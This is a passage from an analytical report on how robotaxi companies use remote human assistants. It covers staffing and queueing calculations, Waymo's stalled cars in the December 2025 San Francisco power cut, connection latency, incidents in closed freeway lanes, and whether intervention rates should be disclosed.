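| Remote driving | None | Up to 10 mph (16 km/h), as a last resort |
| Where staff work | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California |
| Staff on duty | About 70 in February 2026 | Not disclosed |
| How often staff help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

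A Tesla employee can start driving a car remotely only if it is stationary and in good working order, with a good enough connection, though elsewhere the letter allows the employee to take control at up to 2 mph. Remote driving is meant to move a badly placed car without waiting for the emergency services or a Tesla employee to reach it.

Two Waymo incidents show why this could be useful. In August 2025, a fire closed Interstate 280 south of San Francisco, and police escorted drivers the wrong way back to an exit. A Waymo with a passenger tried to keep going, and an officer had to steer it off, according to The Almanac's *Officer steers wayward Waymo to safety after highway fire* (2025). Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that six months later, a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, and a police officer got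 in and moved it. The officer was neither an occupant nor an employee, so a complete model needs a role for strangers who take over a driverless car.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. Specially trained staff can use it to prompt a car stopped on a fast road to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training. Under Shi and colleagues' test, this is assistance if the prompt goes to the planner and driving if it goes straight to the controls, but it is unclear from the letter which applies.

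Every company told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the NTSB found that a Waymo had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended. Markey's office asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or was looking at outdated images, but it has no evidence for either explanation.

A car is probably least able to reject bad advice when it most needs help. It can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But if it asks for help because it can't interpret a scene, it has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation. A model could represent remote assistants the way Calinescu and colleagues represent a driver-monitoring network, with a measured rate for each kind of error. A model that assumes the car filters out all bad advice would omit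 the error that occurred here.

### How many people a fleet needs

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time on 17 February, for 3,000 cars making more than 400,000 trips a week. That is one assistant for about 43 cars. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 705,600 minutes of staff time a week, or less than two minutes per trip on average. The figures don't show how many requests staff handle, how long each one takes, or how much of the time staff are idle.

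The fleet has grown since then. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its entire fleet, in November 2026. With 70 assistants, that would be 64 cars each. This may be manageable, since Waymo reports that its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves.

Queueing theory, which engineers first developed for telephone exchanges, shows how much spare capacity matters. Suppose, purely as a hypothetical, that each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes a minute. That makes 3,000 minutes of work an hour, which keeps 50 people busy. With 70 on duty, and requests arriving at random:

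| Requests | People needed to keep up | What happens with 70 on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 50 | About 1 request in 200 has to wait |
| 30% more | 65 | More than 4 in 10 wait, for about 12 seconds on average |
| 50% more | 75 | The backlog grows by 300 requests an hour |

The service still seems to cope when requests arrive 30% faster than normal, but at 50% the backlog keeps growing. If requests kept arriving at that rate for two hours, 600 cars would be waiting, and the last would wait almost nine minutes.

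In practice, the backlog would eventually level off, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't send new questions. In this example, about 130 cars would be waiting and 70 more would be receiving help, with an average wait of just under two minutes. But in a larger surge, with every car asking ten times an hour, almost 2,600 of the 3,000 would be waiting or receiving help at any moment, and each request would take about 37 minutes to resolve.

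Roboticists have their own measure, fan-out, which is the number of machines one person can handle. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich calculated it from the time a machine can work alone ($N$) and the time a person spends on each interaction ($I$):

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{N}{I} + 1.$$

If a car drives alone for 59 minutes ($N$) and then needs one minute of help ($I$), its fan-out is $N/I + 1 = 60$, so one assistant can support 60 cars. In 2008, Missy Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time a machine spends waiting for human attention ($W$), which changes the first term to $N/(I+W)$. If the assistant needs an extra 30 seconds to understand each new scene, fan-out falls to about 40, and a fleet of 3,000 cars needs 75 assistants instead of 50. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone simulations, including such waits cut the estimated number of drones per operator by up to 67%.

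Fan-out suits an operator who has a fixed group of vehicles, but Waymo's assistants share requests from the whole fleet. In the hypothetical example, if each of the 70 assistants had their own 43 cars, about two requests in three would have to wait because the assistant was busy, compared with one in 200 when the assistants share the work. However, sharing means that a surge in one city can delay answers everywhere. If 1,000 cars in one city each requested help six times an hour while the other 2,000 did so at the usual rate, the company would need 133 assistants.

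Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are. It can bring in more staff, move requests to another centre or make fewer robotaxis available. Taking cars out of service limits future requests, but assistants must still respond to any car already stuck at a junction.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, according to Wang's *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (2026). The outage knocked out traffic signals and disrupted mobile networks. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

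Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but it sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that the car may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

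City officials later cited Waymo data showing that its cars had stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, for a total of at least 53 hours. Video shown at a city hearing included fire engines and buses stuck behind the stopped cars. A Waymo representative acknowledged only a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

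The standard queueing calculation assumes that requests arrive independently. A power cut breaks this assumption because it makes hundreds of cars send almost the same request at once. The confirmation check, which adds safety on an ordinary day, then leaves cars standing in junctions. Flip-Team applies the same penalty for involving a person however busy that person is. But in a fleet, the delay a request causes depends on how many other cars are waiting for help, so a car that can cross safely without help should be set to request it less often as the queue lengthens.

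The emergency services also had to wait. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's first-responder hotline and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. According to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, Waymo said the surge delayed hotline answers as well as help for the cars. If each call had needed ten minutes, all 31 would have taken about five hours of staff time. Reserving a few people for the hotline would therefore have taken little staff time and let them deal first with the cars blocking fire engines.

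Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The queue supports much of that judgement, since a company can plan for a surge. But Waymo also chose to have its cars request confirmation at signals they can usually cross by themselves, so staffing and software design both contributed.

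The stoppages also raise doubts about how to classify the cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in a post for Stanford CIS that a car's level depends on what it does while it waits for help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, it is Level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably the better label. Smith wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. Formal models need one too, because without it they would classify a car blocking a fire engine as safely stopped.

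### Delay and lost connections

Markey's office also asked how long a signal takes to travel between the car and the staff. This delay does not include the wait for a free assistant or the time the assistant needs to answer.

| Company | Delay in one direction |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms to US centres, 250 ms to centres abroad (medians) |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
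| Motional | 300 ms from car to staff, 80 ms back |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

The longer delay in communicating with Waymo's assistants in the Philippines is a weak reason to consider their advice unsafe, although Markey's office treats it as a safety risk. The extra distance adds about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, while an answer takes several seconds on an ordinary day and took much longer in the power cut. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in five seconds, so it has to check any advice against the current scene, wherever the assistant is.

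Delay matters much more when a person drives the vehicle remotely than when they only assist it. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but knows of no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. Tesla, the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive remotely, did not disclose its delay.

A lost connection is more dangerous than a slow one. When the connection drops, Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Motional's bring themselves to a controlled stop. Markey's office considers this proof that the cars depend on timely human help. It may equally show that they can manage without help long enough to stop, as Level 4 requires, though the San Francisco stoppages suggest that the problem is where they stop.

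Designers can give remote driving its own operational design domain, limited to places and speeds from which the car can still stop safely by itself if the connection fails. The stopping distance can be calculated as for UN Regulation 157. If the car takes half a second to detect the failure and then brakes at 4 m/s², the results are:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.5 m |
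| 10 mph | 4.7 m |
| 65 mph | 120 m |

Tesla's 10 mph limit therefore keeps the stopping distance to roughly a car's length. But such a domain must cover location as well as speed, because the car also has to stop somewhere safe. A car crossing a railway line at 10 mph can stop within five metres and still be on the tracks. The controller should let the remote driver start the crossing only if the car could finish it alone. The race-car software worked similarly, accepting a driver's commands only while it had a safe way to continue without them.

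The limit also rules out remote driving in some of the cases where it would be most useful, such as moving stranded cars after a disaster disables the mobile network. In San Francisco, Tesla's method could have helped only where the connection still worked and an employee was free.

### Closed freeway lanes

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. The first half of the timeline below comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA in July.

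| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix, six times in all |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to resume freeway trips with updated software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven more incidents in closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

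In one of the later incidents, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101. On Interstate 280, another car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering active roadworks even after Waymo took corrective measures. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway trips in other states too.

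The DMV's stated reasons do not mention remote staff, so it is unclear whether any of the cars requested help. The July recall report suggests why some may not have. It attributes the spring incidents to software that either did not recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. A car that doesn't recognise a closure has nothing to prompt a request, and Waymo's assistants don't watch cars that haven't sent one. Level 3 cars have the same gap, since they too must detect a problem before requesting that the driver take over.

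Once a car is inside the closure, advice may come too late to prevent danger. At 65 mph, the car travels about 145 metres in five seconds, past workers and parked machinery. The summer remedy slowed cars that detected possible roadworks and made assistants better able to help those that had already entered. Both measures require someone or something to notice the mistake first. Waymo's 2 mph tool would not help a moving car because it works only after the car has stopped.

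Remote staff could do more by acting on the whole fleet. Waymo could load planned closures into its maps before the work starts, and its July filing describes operational changes of this kind. After one car entered a closure, staff could also route the others away from that road. Rerouting might have stopped some of the seven cars in May or the three on Route 101, depending on how far apart they arrived. A person or program would have to look for patterns across cars, which is a different job from responding to one car's request.

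Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. A second recall, for junctions where police direct traffic, followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### Should companies publish intervention rates?

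Markey argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without knowing how often people help them. Missy Cummings, co-author of the 2008 drone study, thinks companies hide the number because it would show "how not-capable these systems really are", as quoted in Futurism. The companies reply in their letters that the figures are trade secrets. Waymo adds that the raw number of requests is not material, since its cars resolve most of them before anyone answers. May Mobility says companies count interventions differently, so comparisons could be misleading.

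The objection about comparisons is sound. A company could improve its score on a count of requests by making its cars request help less often, even when they should, and counts of disengagements have the same flaw. A count of requests would also mix questions about whether a passenger has left a mess with questions about a school bus. A high count alone does not show that a car is below Level 4, because the level depends on who drives and who provides the fallback.

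According to Motional's letter, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These percentages show that the mix has changed, but not whether the total number of interactions fell, stayed the same or rose.

Waymo's strongest defence is its crash record. In February, it reported 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million driverless miles. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. These results already include the effect of any help from remote staff, so a high rate of intervention wouldn't make them worse.

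But crash rates do not measure how well the service works when staff can't keep up. They may not include a car that blocks a fire engine for ten minutes, and they don't include one that drives through roadworks without hitting anyone. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger for reliability when staff are overloaded than for Markey's broader question about autonomy.

Regulators could ask for figures that answer that narrower question:

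- the time cars wait for an answer, both in a typical hour and in the worst hour of the year;
- the number of stops in live traffic lanes that last more than two minutes;
- the share of answers that later prove wrong, and the share of those that the car followed.

The first two would tell competitors little about how the software drives, and San Francisco officials have already cited Waymo's stoppage data in public. The third is more sensitive, but a regulator could collect it in confidence. Waymo told Markey that it could not put such details in a letter that might be published without legal protection, which does not rule out sharing them confidentially with a regulator. Markey's office has asked NHTSA to investigate, and the senator is working on a bill to restrict how companies use remote operators.
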